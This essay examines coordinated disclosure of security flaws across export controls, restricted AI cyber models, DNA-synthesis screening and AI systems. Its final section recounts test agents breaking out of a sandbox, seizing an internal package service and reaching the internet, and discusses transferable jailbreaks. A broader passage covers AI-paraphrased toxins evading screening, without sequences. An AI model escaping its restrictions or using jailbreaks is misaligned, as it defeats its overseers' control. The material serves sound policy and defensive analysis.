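In December 2013 the 41 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods, added export controls related to "intrusion software". European companies had sold surveillance programs to governments that used them against dissidents, and the members wanted such sales to require a license. The new controls covered the systems that create, deliver or command intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

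Researchers objected when the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the export controls in May 2015. A working exploit counted as technology for developing intrusion software, so a researcher in Texas who found a flaw might need a licence to explain it to the product's maker in Germany, or to a foreign colleague in the same office. Google expected to need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. A licence can take weeks, and attackers may already be using the flaw. The rules also exempted published information, so a researcher could avoid needing a licence by making the flaw public. Export law had created the same perverse incentive in the bird flu case.

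Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo that autumn, citing the legal difficulties. The Commerce Department received more than 200 comments, most of them hostile, and dropped its draft. In 2017 the member countries agreed to exempt vulnerability disclosure and the response to cyber incidents. The US rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

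### Mythos and Astra

The earlier disputes involving cryptographers, the NSA and exporters were over findings and tools that people had made. In 2026 two AI companies began to withhold models that could find flaws and write exploits with little human help. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing, whose first partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation.

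The programmer Simon Willison discussed the decision that day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). He reported that Anthropic had asked an earlier public model, Claude Opus 4.6, to turn flaws in Firefox into working exploits. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and Willison observed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to attract attention. But he checked Anthropic's claim to have found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, the operating system whose flaws Ozment and Schechter had counted, and traced a recent fix to code of that age. He concluded that the caution was justified.

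OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra in September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra generally, with safeguards to block harmful requests, but to give its most advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, which OpenAI would not name. The company regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so it has a commercial interest in deciding who counts as a defender.

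Anthropic chose its partners by how much damage an attack on them could do. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, to the original 50 or so. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

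OpenAI offers several levels of access through its Daybreak programme. Thousands of security professionals take part, but ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that a specialised model released in November went only to selected customers at the highest level, Daybreak Red. Approved security firms can use restricted models on a client's behalf without giving the client access. OpenAI's listed safeguards for this work include identity checks, an agreed scope for the tests, logging and human oversight.

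These checks vary in strength. Max Justicz, who runs the technical side of a robotics company and looks for flaws as a hobby, said he joined the lower level, Daybreak Blue, by uploading a photograph of his driving licence. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that Justicz then pointed the model GPT-5.6 Sol at code in which he had once found a bug and asked it to find others at least as bad. Two hours later he had a flaw that could let an attacker take over servers running Ubuntu, a common version of Linux. He reported it, and the maintainers fixed it. He also complained that OpenAI had since made Daybreak Blue worse at finding flaws.

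Many more defenders have no access. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools, and its 200 or so partners make up at most about one in a thousand of them. Excluded organisations still benefit when a partner fixes shared software such as Linux, but nobody checks the programs that only they use. Project Zero refuses to give selected customers early warning, but an AI company has a better reason to give only some organisations access, because a partner with the model can find and fix flaws in its own code.

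### If public models find the same flaws

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both for all customers because it had no other way to comply immediately. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

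The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. The government's side is not public, so outsiders can't judge whether it had other evidence.

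Critics can also use this objection against Project Glasswing. If public models find the same flaws, keeping Mythos Preview from most defenders does little to stop attackers. Anthropic's answer in April relied on the difference between finding a flaw and exploiting it. In its Firefox test, Mythos Preview was far better at exploiting flaws than Anthropic's earlier public model.

The gap lasted only until August, when the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of the model and argues that it came without meaningful safeguards. On a set of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate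 back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has reason to stress the danger, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already published its own assessment, which ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable model of its kind.

Restricting Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders four or five months, longer than a normal embargo. Fasano and colleagues say partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. It is harder to find out how many they fixed.

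It is also unclear how much harm GLM-5.3 has done. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, relays AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its release. This counts a little against the most severe warnings. But investigators often can't tell which tools an attacker used, and a careful break-in may take longer than a month to discover.

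### Five thousand reports

Anthropic also scans open-source software. Anyone can read this code, and volunteers often maintain it. Anthropic publishes running totals on a dashboard. Alan Coopersmith, an Oracle engineer, copied an early count to a security mailing list, so readers can compare May with November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
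| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The first column comes from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the second from Anthropic (2026). The 12% understates how often maintainers eventually fix the vulnerabilities reported to them, because the total includes reports sent in late October that nobody has had time to act on. If the number of reports keeps growing quickly, the share can stay low even when every maintainer meets a 90-day deadline.

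The shortfall can't be due only to recent reports. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, 967 of the 1,596 reports made by then, or 61%, would still have no known patch after more than five months.

Some of those 967 reports were probably wrong or unimportant. Anthropic pays six security firms to check findings, and they judged 94% of the ones they reviewed to be real. But it sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without this check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for raw findings. The company also misses some fixes that maintainers make without announcing them. The true share is therefore likely to be higher than 12%, but outsiders can't say by how much.

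VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, examined Anthropic's records about five months into the project. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the dashboard listed 421 patches while the detailed ledger beneath it listed 202. Maintainers had already fixed 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Anthropic replies on its dashboard that maintainers apply their own rules, which the model doesn't have access to, and that the security firms agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 88% of cases. Both sides can be right, but the maintainers have to do the work, and they know best how people use their software. VulnCheck has an interest in the matter too, because it sells vulnerability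 data.

Maintainers' accounts are mixed. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a program that transfers data on billions of devices, received five findings from Mythos Preview, and only one was a genuine vulnerability. But he has also said that his project had gone from receiving many worthless AI reports to receiving many good ones, and that he spends hours a day on them. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, described the same change. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a joint report by the EU agency ENISA and the EU's incident response team, which found that maintainers had confirmed 95% of the 88 possible issues they assessed.

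Between May and November, the total number of Anthropic's reports grew by about 149 a week and the total number of known patches by about 23. At those rates, flaws were found faster than they were fixed, at least where volunteers did the fixing. Anthropic acknowledged in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly, and that progress was now limited by checking and repairing flaws rather than finding them. Organisations with paid staff do better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in one version of Firefox, and business customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 in three weeks, mostly in code they owned.

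The bottleneck also leaves Anthropic with a stockpile of unreported vulnerabilities. By November the security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, and Anthropic had passed 1,862 of them to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates or flaws that nobody will bother to fix, but the rest are zero-days. Anthropic intends to report them, unlike the NSA with EternalBlue, but a thief could use either stockpile.

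Outsiders can partly check this secret list. For each finding in its ledger, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short string computed from the details. Nobody can feasibly work out the flaw from the hash, but once the details are public, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. A match shows that Anthropic didn't change the finding after posting the hash, but not that the finding was worth reporting or that Anthropic listed everything it knew.

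### Shorter deadlines

In November 2026, two of the most active finders gave maintainers less time, even though fixing may have fallen behind. One of them, Project Zero, dropped its 14-day grace period and the 30 days it used to allow for installing a patch. It now publishes 90 days after a report, whether or not the flaw is fixed. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028 (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*).

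She gives three reasons. AI makes it more likely that an attacker will find the same flaw during the embargo. It also lets attackers work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so withholding the details afterwards protects few people. In one of Anthropic's tests, a small version of GLM-5.3 took public information about two known flaws and built a working exploit in eight hours for $20.40. Finally, Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can't negotiate over each one.

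Anthropic followed three days later with *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), which sets limits of 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others. The limits apply to reports sent from January 2027 onward. The company says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no figures.

Whether a shorter deadline helps depends on how makers respond. Take a flaw that its maker would fix in 60 days under a 90-day limit. A 30-day limit might make the maker finish on day 30, which saves 30 days of secret attacks. Or the maker might still need 60 days, in which case everyone can read about an open flaw for 30 days. If p is the chance that the maker speeds up, the shorter limit reduces the expected number of attacks only when

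p > 1 − r(secret) / r(published)

At the rates used earlier for a software flaw, 0.1 attacks a year while it is secret and 2 a year after publication, p must exceed 95%. If rediscovery raises the secret rate to 1 a year, p need only exceed 50%. More rediscovery strengthens the case for short deadlines, as both companies argue, but the case still fails if most makers can't meet them. About half the fixes for flaws in Project Zero's 2026 reports took longer than 42 days, so many would have missed a 30-day limit.

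Makers told Project Zero that if it cut its deadline immediately, some of them might stop trying to meet it, and others would fix the bugs it reported ahead of more serious ones, so the team shortened the deadline in stages. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who found the switch that stopped WannaCry, expects maintainers to "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*.

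The two policies also treat severity differently. Silvanovich ignores it because a flaw's severity doesn't change the chance that an attacker finds it. This agrees with the expected-loss model, in which L cancels for a single flaw. But a volunteer with 50 reports has to decide which to fix first, and a single deadline for all of them doesn't help with that. Anthropic's two limits at least rank the reports, though they depend on ratings that maintainers often dispute.

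Anthropic's rules are also less strict than they look. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress, and commits the company to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. The new limits don't cover findings that no human has reviewed. When serious flaws passed the old 90-day deadline, the company did not publish them. In November it gave their maintainers another 30 days. This was probably good for users, but Project Zero's experience suggests that software makers work to a deadline only if they believe it will be enforced.

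### Closer to biology, in places

Kaufman thought openness suited computing because somebody could fix the product quickly and at little cost. Those conditions now hold less well for an overworked volunteer project. Attackers also react sooner. On 21 October 2026, security firms disclosed serious flaws in PHP, a language used by about 70% of websites. Cloudflare then saw attempts to exploit them rise into the millions, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*. It isn't clear whether the attackers used AI.

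Some of the response also resembles biosecurity. Anthropic and OpenAI vet the people who may use their strongest tools, and OpenAI won't name all of them. But the two fields are moving in opposite directions on how long to keep flaws secret. Cautious biologists keep a weakness secret for longer when they can't fix it. Project Zero and Anthropic plan to shorten the period of secrecy because they no longer expect the secret to last.

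However many flaws are reported, software patches can still be drafted much faster than vaccines. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and models can draft the patches. In November, OpenAI sent proposed fixes with 304 critical findings in the Linux kernel, though maintainers still have to test each fix.

The backlog may also shrink if the supply of flaws is limited, a question Rescorla asked in 2004. Anthropic hopes defenders will gain a permanent advantage once models have cleaned up old code and can check new code before release. Early results from Firefox suggest this will take more than one pass. Months after Mozilla fixed the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 that Mozilla rated as high severity. Some may have been in code written since the spring, but Mythos Preview, one of the strongest models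 available, had missed the others.

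## Testing DNA order screening as software is tested

Developers can patch some weaknesses in biosecurity, such as flaws in the programs that screen DNA orders. In 2023, two Microsoft researchers found a flaw in several of these programs. They handled it as a security team would handle a browser flaw, except that they took far longer to publish.

### What the companies check

A scientist who wants to study a protein can send the DNA sequence that encodes it to a synthesis company and receive the DNA within days. Most customers are working on drugs, crops or industrial chemistry, but anyone can look up the sequences of some dangerous organisms, including the 1918 influenza virus. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* calls synthetic DNA the most promising place to intervene, because each order shows who the customer is and what they want. Software has no equivalent checkpoint, since an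 exploit can do damage as soon as someone writes it, while a toxin has to be made from its design before it can harm anyone.

Companies screen both the order and the customer. Their software compares the ordered DNA, and the protein it would produce, with a database of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. Close matches are reviewed further. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026), companies check who the customer is, whether the institution is legitimate and whether the stated purpose is plausible. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains that governments list the organisms and toxins they regulate but not the sequences to look for, so companies have had to compile the sequences themselves.

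The programs do well on ordinary sequences. NIST, the US standards agency, sent their developers a test set without saying which sequences were dangerous. Every program caught more than 95% of the dangerous ones, according to Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*.

A program could catch even more by flagging anything slightly suspicious, but false alarms are expensive to investigate. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that James Diggans, head of biosecurity at Twist Bioscience, said "close to zero" people had tried to produce malicious proteins. If one order in a million were malicious and a program wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, staff would have to investigate about 10,000 harmless orders for each malicious one.

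Companies have mostly screened DNA orders voluntarily. In 2024 no country legally required them to, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, Carter and colleagues, 2024). Many follow a protocol from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group with more than 40 members in ten countries. The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023. A 2024 US framework added a financial incentive, directing federal research money to companies that screen, but officials were rewriting it by late 2025. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026) notes that Britain, New Zealand and the EU have also put forward guidance or legislation.

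Some sellers still don't screen orders at all, so a better screening program won't stop a dangerous order placed with one of them.

### A zero-day in biology

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, needed an example for a workshop on AI and biosecurity in October 2023. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer, whether freely available AI tools could rewrite a toxin so that screening programs would no longer recognise it.

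A protein is a chain of amino acids whose order determines how the chain folds, and the folded shape largely determines what the protein does. Different chains can fold into similar shapes, so a rewritten toxin might still work even though its sequence no longer looks like the original. Horvitz and Wittmann called this rewriting paraphrasing, because it is like changing a text's words while trying to keep its meaning. Working only on computers, they generated thousands of variants of ricin, a well-known poison. Twist and another large supplier, Integrated DNA Technologies, agreed to run the variants through their screening software, which let them through.

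In *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz dates the first written report to 27 October 2023. It went to only a few people. Horvitz and Wittmann worked directly with the chief executives and chief scientists of the two suppliers, and quietly shared the paper with trusted contacts, including some in government. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, brought the paper to the workshop. According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), he told Horvitz, "You probably don't want to distribute this."

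In a Microsoft Research podcast, Horvitz recalls that a White House biosecurity official called the flaw the first zero-day in AI and biosecurity. Jake Beal's team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs. When Beal tested the program on 10,000 altered versions of a toxin, it caught almost none of them.

Horvitz asked Microsoft's security executives how they handled zero-days, and on their advice set up a team modelled on a computer emergency response team (CERT). It brought together the two DNA suppliers, developers of screening software from BBN, Battelle and Aclid, a researcher at the University of Birmingham, and the nonprofit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). Some of these organisations were competitors, and all kept the work confidential.

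They also had to decide whom else to tell. They reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be included. With such people, Beal said, "there's no point in trying to erect a door behind them". This reasoning makes sense for secrecy, since these people could find the flaw themselves, but it is less reliable as a test of trust, because someone able to repeat the experiment could still have bad intentions.

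Wittmann says the major screening programs had a fix within one or two weeks. But a program adjusted to catch altered ricin might still miss other altered toxins, so the team widened the test to 72 proteins. Of these, 62 were toxins, most of them under export controls, and ten were from viruses. The researchers generated about 76,000 variants and acted as attackers, while the developers revised their programs and tried again.

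| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Microsoft finds the flaw and privately tells suppliers and officials |
| Within about two weeks | Developers have a first fix |
| July 2024 | The team tells IGSC members about the flaw and where to get updated software |
| December 2024 | The team publishes a preprint that leaves out sensitive details |
| 2 October 2025 | *Science* publishes the paper |

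This is coordinated disclosure in two stages, first to the developers who could write the patch and then to the companies that had to install it. Diggans, who chairs the IGSC's board, says members were grateful to hear about the problem and the solution together. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says companies have now adopted the patches globally, but this can be true only of companies that screen orders.

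### What the patches caught

Before the patches, results varied widely between programs. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one program flagged only about 23% of the variants. Some tests with ricin variants caught none. After the patches, the programs caught 72% on average. The difference between the two percentages doesn't measure the improvement, because the first is for a single program and the second is an average.

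*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, gives an average detection rate of 97% for variants that computer measures rated as more likely to work like the original protein. Most news reports used this figure, often stating it as about 3% still getting through. The lower overall rate is less of a concern, because a variant that has lost its toxicity is harmless and flagging it wastes a reviewer's time.

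Someone who wanted a working toxin would probably have to order several variants, since no computer measure can guarantee that a particular one works. If each variant has a 3% chance of passing screening and the chances are independent, the chance that two both pass is less than 1 in 1,000. The chances are probably not independent, however, because a program that misses one variant may miss others like it.

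The team never made the proteins, so all these figures depend on computer predictions, and nobody knows how many of the variants would have been poisonous. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that turning a design into enough working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. He still thought the risk was serious and wanted action before AI made that work cheaper.

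In a separate study, *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested in the laboratory whether redesigned proteins still worked, using harmless proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones. They found that a variant could have nearly the same predicted shape as the original protein and still not work. They concluded that current design tools could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept its activity and escaped screening. The original flaw in screening, though real, was therefore probably less dangerous than headlines about undetectable toxins suggested.

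The team then looked for weaknesses in its own patches. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) took 5,505 sequences that most of the programs had already caught and cut them into about 700,000 fragments, since a buyer might order a gene in pieces. Two of the four patched programs still detected the fragments reliably, including those shorter than the minimum screening length in the 2024 US framework. The third missed too many fragments and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better.

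All four programs still work by looking for resemblance to known proteins. If a future AI tool designed a dangerous protein unlike any of these, the programs would have nothing to match it with. Wittmann and colleagues think current AI tools largely can't do this, but no program that predicts what a sequence does is ready for use. Diggans wants someone to repeat the whole test every six months, because the design tools the team used were already two years old when the paper appeared.

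### Two years of deciding what to publish

Wittmann says that patching took a week or two and writing the first paper took a month, but deciding what the published version should include took between a year and a half and two years. The paper appeared in *Science* 706 days after the date on the first report. Even the preprint came more than 13 months after that date, a wait about twice as long as Project Zero's longest embargo. In software, the timing of publication usually depends on the fix, but here the fix was ready long before anyone had agreed on what was safe to publish.

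The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness so that other researchers could check the work and build on it, while others thought the details could help an attacker. The 2024 preprint left out much of the data, and *Science* rejected the first version submitted because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. The reviewers asked for some of the details the team had withheld.

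With IBBIS, Horvitz's team built the kind of system for sharing sensitive details that the H5N1 review board had lacked in 2012. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS and a co-author of the paper, says they asked of each piece of data whether making it public would change the risk at all. This let them publish more than they had in the preprint. They put the rest under managed access in three tiers:

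- **The altered sequences.** These might save an attacker the trouble of setting up the design tools.
- **The sequences with the screening results.** These would help more, because they show which variants the programs missed.
- **The software.** The complete set of programs could help an attacker most, but other researchers need it to repeat the study or build better screening.

An applicant gives IBBIS their name, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Alexanian says the rules start from reasons to exclude someone, so anyone with a recognisable institution and a reason for wanting the data should get access fairly easily. People without an institution can explain why they have none. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons, which they can dispute.

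The scheme also allows IBBIS to declassify data once the risk subsides. This could happen if screening improves enough to catch all the old variants, or if new design tools make variants so easy to produce that hiding the old ones protects nobody. Microsoft funded an endowment to run the scheme permanently, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

A reader who wants to check the paper no longer has to trust its authors or ask them for a favour. But the gatekeeper is not entirely independent, since Microsoft funds the scheme and an IBBIS employee helped write the paper. A critic of the study might reasonably want some committee members to have no connection with either organisation. The confidentiality agreements may also prevent someone who finds a mistake in the restricted data from publishing the evidence in full.

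Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. Wittmann and colleagues used IBBIS again for the data behind their 2026 study of fragments, and Alexanian says other researchers have discussed similar arrangements. If later teams can reuse the rules, they shouldn't need two years to decide.

### Fragments of the 1918 virus

In the same month that Horvitz and Wittmann wrote their first report, Kevin Esvelt's team at MIT was testing the companies in a different way, by ordering DNA fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 of them. The FBI approved the test. Two graduate students placed the orders and disguised them with simple methods. According to an opinion article in DC Journal, 36 of the 38 companies shipped the fragments, including 12 of the 13 IGSC members tested. The University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC)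 reports that the group also obtained the genetic material for ricin.

| | Paraphrase Project | 1918 fragment test |
|---|---|---|
| What it tested | Screening software | The whole process from order to delivery |
| What the testers used | Computer files | Real orders for DNA |
| Who agreed to it | The companies taking part | The FBI |
| Who could fix the problem | Software developers | Companies and lawmakers |

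Real orders are a better test of what happens in practice. Staff may approve an order that the program correctly flagged because the customer seems respectable, and a test on computer files can't detect that. But the MIT test doesn't show that anyone could have made the virus. That would have taken a skilled person and a laboratory, although Esvelt (2024), in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, told a Senate committee that thousands of people have the skill to make viruses from synthetic DNA.

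Esvelt also described the result for the public in *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, writing that the material had been surprisingly easy to obtain, even from companies that check their orders. In a later paper, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Esvelt blamed the law more than the companies, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. US rules controlled the complete virus but not fragments of its DNA, so a company that shipped a fragment broke no rule.

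This helps explain why Esvelt went public while Horvitz stayed silent for more than a year. Horvitz could give the flaw to a handful of developers, who had a fix in two weeks. Esvelt needed a change to federal regulation, and officials and legislators often act only when voters or newspapers take an interest. The Bugtraq members who published flaws in the 1990s used public pressure in the same way against companies.

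The case against the publicity is that it advertised a weakness nobody could fix quickly. "Surprisingly easy" is also close to the claim that had caught al-Zawahiri's attention. The articles added little technical knowledge, because most of what an attacker would need was already public, including the sequence of the virus, but they risked giving the idea to someone who hadn't considered it.

In an earlier case, in 2006, journalists at *The Guardian* ordered part of a viral genome and reported how easy it had been. Bakerlee and Alexanian think the disclosure "probably" did more good than harm. The US guidance on screening followed four years later, which fits their view but doesn't show that the article led to the guidance. They consider it fairly safe to say in general that some companies screen badly, but would treat a list of those companies as an information hazard. By that standard,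 it is acceptable to report that 36 of 38 companies shipped the fragments.

It is even harder to tell whether the 1918 disclosure helped. In the autumn of 2023, before Esvelt announced anything, the White House had already called for stress tests of screening, so the 2024 US framework is poor evidence of his influence. The MIT result probably strengthened the argument for binding rules, since almost every IGSC member in the test had shipped the fragments despite the group's voluntary protocol.

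The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) also planned realistic test orders, but with DNA companies involved in the design. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes EBRC's project for 2024 and 2025, in which different types of customers would order sequences that pose different levels of risk. EBRC intended to consult DNA companies, law enforcement and security agencies about what to test. Companies that help design the tests are more likely to accept a bad result, though they may also steer the testers away from their weakest points.

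### How far red-teaming can go

Under the expected-loss model, a flaw in screening software is a good candidate for red-teaming because developers can fix it quickly. The invented pathogen weakness led to 0.02 expected attacks over 20 years of secrecy, at 0.001 a year. At the same rate, a software flaw that is fixed in two weeks leads to about 0.00004 expected attacks before the patch. Waiting for someone else to find the screening flaw would also have been risky, because the design tools were freely available and an expert could repeat the experiment in hours. Diggans told Horvitz he was glad that Microsoft had found it first.

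Regular testing needs people to do it and people to receive the results. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis. Alexanian wants IBBIS to help build a channel through which AI developers can report a discovery, before publishing it, to the people who must respond. Biosecurity would then have something permanent like CERT/CC, and people who make a discovery would not need to assemble a team from personal contacts, as Horvitz did.

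Bug bounties could attract more testers, but a bounty for screening flaws would need stricter rules than Google's bounty for Chrome. To claim a reward, an entrant would have to produce sequences that escape detection, and those sequences would remain hazardous even if the organiser rejected the claim. Some entrants might order real DNA to prove that a flaw exists. A safer scheme would admit only vetted entrants, limit them to tests on computers and send every report to one trusted recipient. It would also need a deadline, so that companies couldn't use confidentiality terms to ignore a flaw.

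Bakerlee and Alexanian make the main argument against spreading this practice through biology. They ask students not to brainstorm new ways to cause harm, including by red-teaming. Like Kaufman, they expect biological weaknesses to be much harder to patch than software, and they add that knowing about a particular threat may not change what anyone should do. Cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and vaccines that developers can adapt quickly would help against many diseases, including ones nobody has thought of. They make an exception for sharing information about a threat with a few people who could develop a countermeasure.

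Alexanian helped write both this advice and the paper in *Science*. The two are consistent because Horvitz could report his finding to developers who could act on it, while a student who imagines a new way to defeat the immune system has nobody to report it to. The same reasoning would allow tests of a laboratory's locks, a hospital's outbreak plan or a company's checks on its customers, since testers can find faults and managers can correct them without anyone designing a more dangerous organism.

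Screening also addresses only part of the danger. Wittmann describes it as one of many defences that will be needed, and Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants safeguards in the AI design tools as well. Drew Endy of Stanford worries that attention to software flaws distracts from a larger threat, secret government weapons programmes. A government can make its own DNA instead of ordering it, so patching a company's screening software would not stop it.

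## Reporting flaws and incidents in AI systems

The developers who heard about Horvitz's toxins could fix their screening programs within two weeks. AI companies use much the same process for ordinary software flaws in their products. OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, asks the finder not to discuss the flaw publicly until it is fixed, and can assign CVE identifiers itself. Its policy excludes flaws in model behavior, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI asks people to report these flaws through separate channels.

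### Flaws that are hard to patch

A browser flaw is usually a mistake in particular lines of code, whereas a flaw in an AI model may be a tendency to behave badly some of the time. That tendency comes from billions of numbers set during training, so engineers can't find one wrong number and correct it. They can retrain the model, filter its answers or monitor how people use it, but each may make the behaviour rarer without ending it.

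Suppose a jailbreak works in 10% of attempts, and better safeguards cut that to 1%. Someone who can make 100 independent attempts still has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. If the company also closes the account after five failures, the chance falls to about 5%, at least until the attacker opens another account. The figures are invented, but they show why a company may get more protection from watching its users than from changing the model.

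OpenAI once paused internal access to a model built for long tasks because it had failed in ways that the company's pre-release tests had not caught. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff used the failures to write new tests, adjusted the training, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access. A software maker would regard several of these steps as workarounds.

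An intrusion in July 2026 shows the difference between flaws in software and flaws in a model's behavior. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, models that can use tools and act on their own, when some of them broke out of the test and into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an earlier warning. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They took the service offline and reported the flaw to JFrog, the software's maker, the next day, which was fast even for coordinated disclosure. Tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents began using a different, previously unknown flaw in the same product to reach the internet. JFrog could patch both software flaws, but OpenAI was responsible for fixing the agents' tendency to look for ways around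 their restrictions, which persisted after the tests resumed.

A flaw in a model's behaviour can also affect several companies at once, because they train similar models in similar ways. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues developed jailbreaks on openly available models and found that some also worked on commercial chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so telling only one of these companies would have left the others exposed.

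In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed standard reports for AI flaws, legal protection for the researchers who find them, and shared coordination among those affected. Standard reports would help because a developer can't easily act on a flaw without knowing which version has it and how often it occurs. Legal protection may matter more for AI than for other software. A security researcher can buy a program and attack their own copy, but many of the strongest models run only on the company's computers, so the company can close a critic's account. Coordination is probably the hardest part. The companies that kept Spectre and Meltdown secret were all working towards a patch, but a jailbreak may never have one, so an embargo that waits for a complete fix could last forever. It would work better to end the embargo on a fixed date and publish how often the flaw still occurs on that day.

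### Warning governments about capabilities

A model can be dangerous even when it works as its developer intended. If it is very good at finding software flaws, the people who need to know include hospitals and power companies, which can't change the model themselves. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes telling such people before the public, in a process based loosely on coordinated disclosure. Whoever discovers the capability would report it to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", mainly government agencies responsible for a particular risk, who would have as much time as possible to respond before the capability became publicly known.

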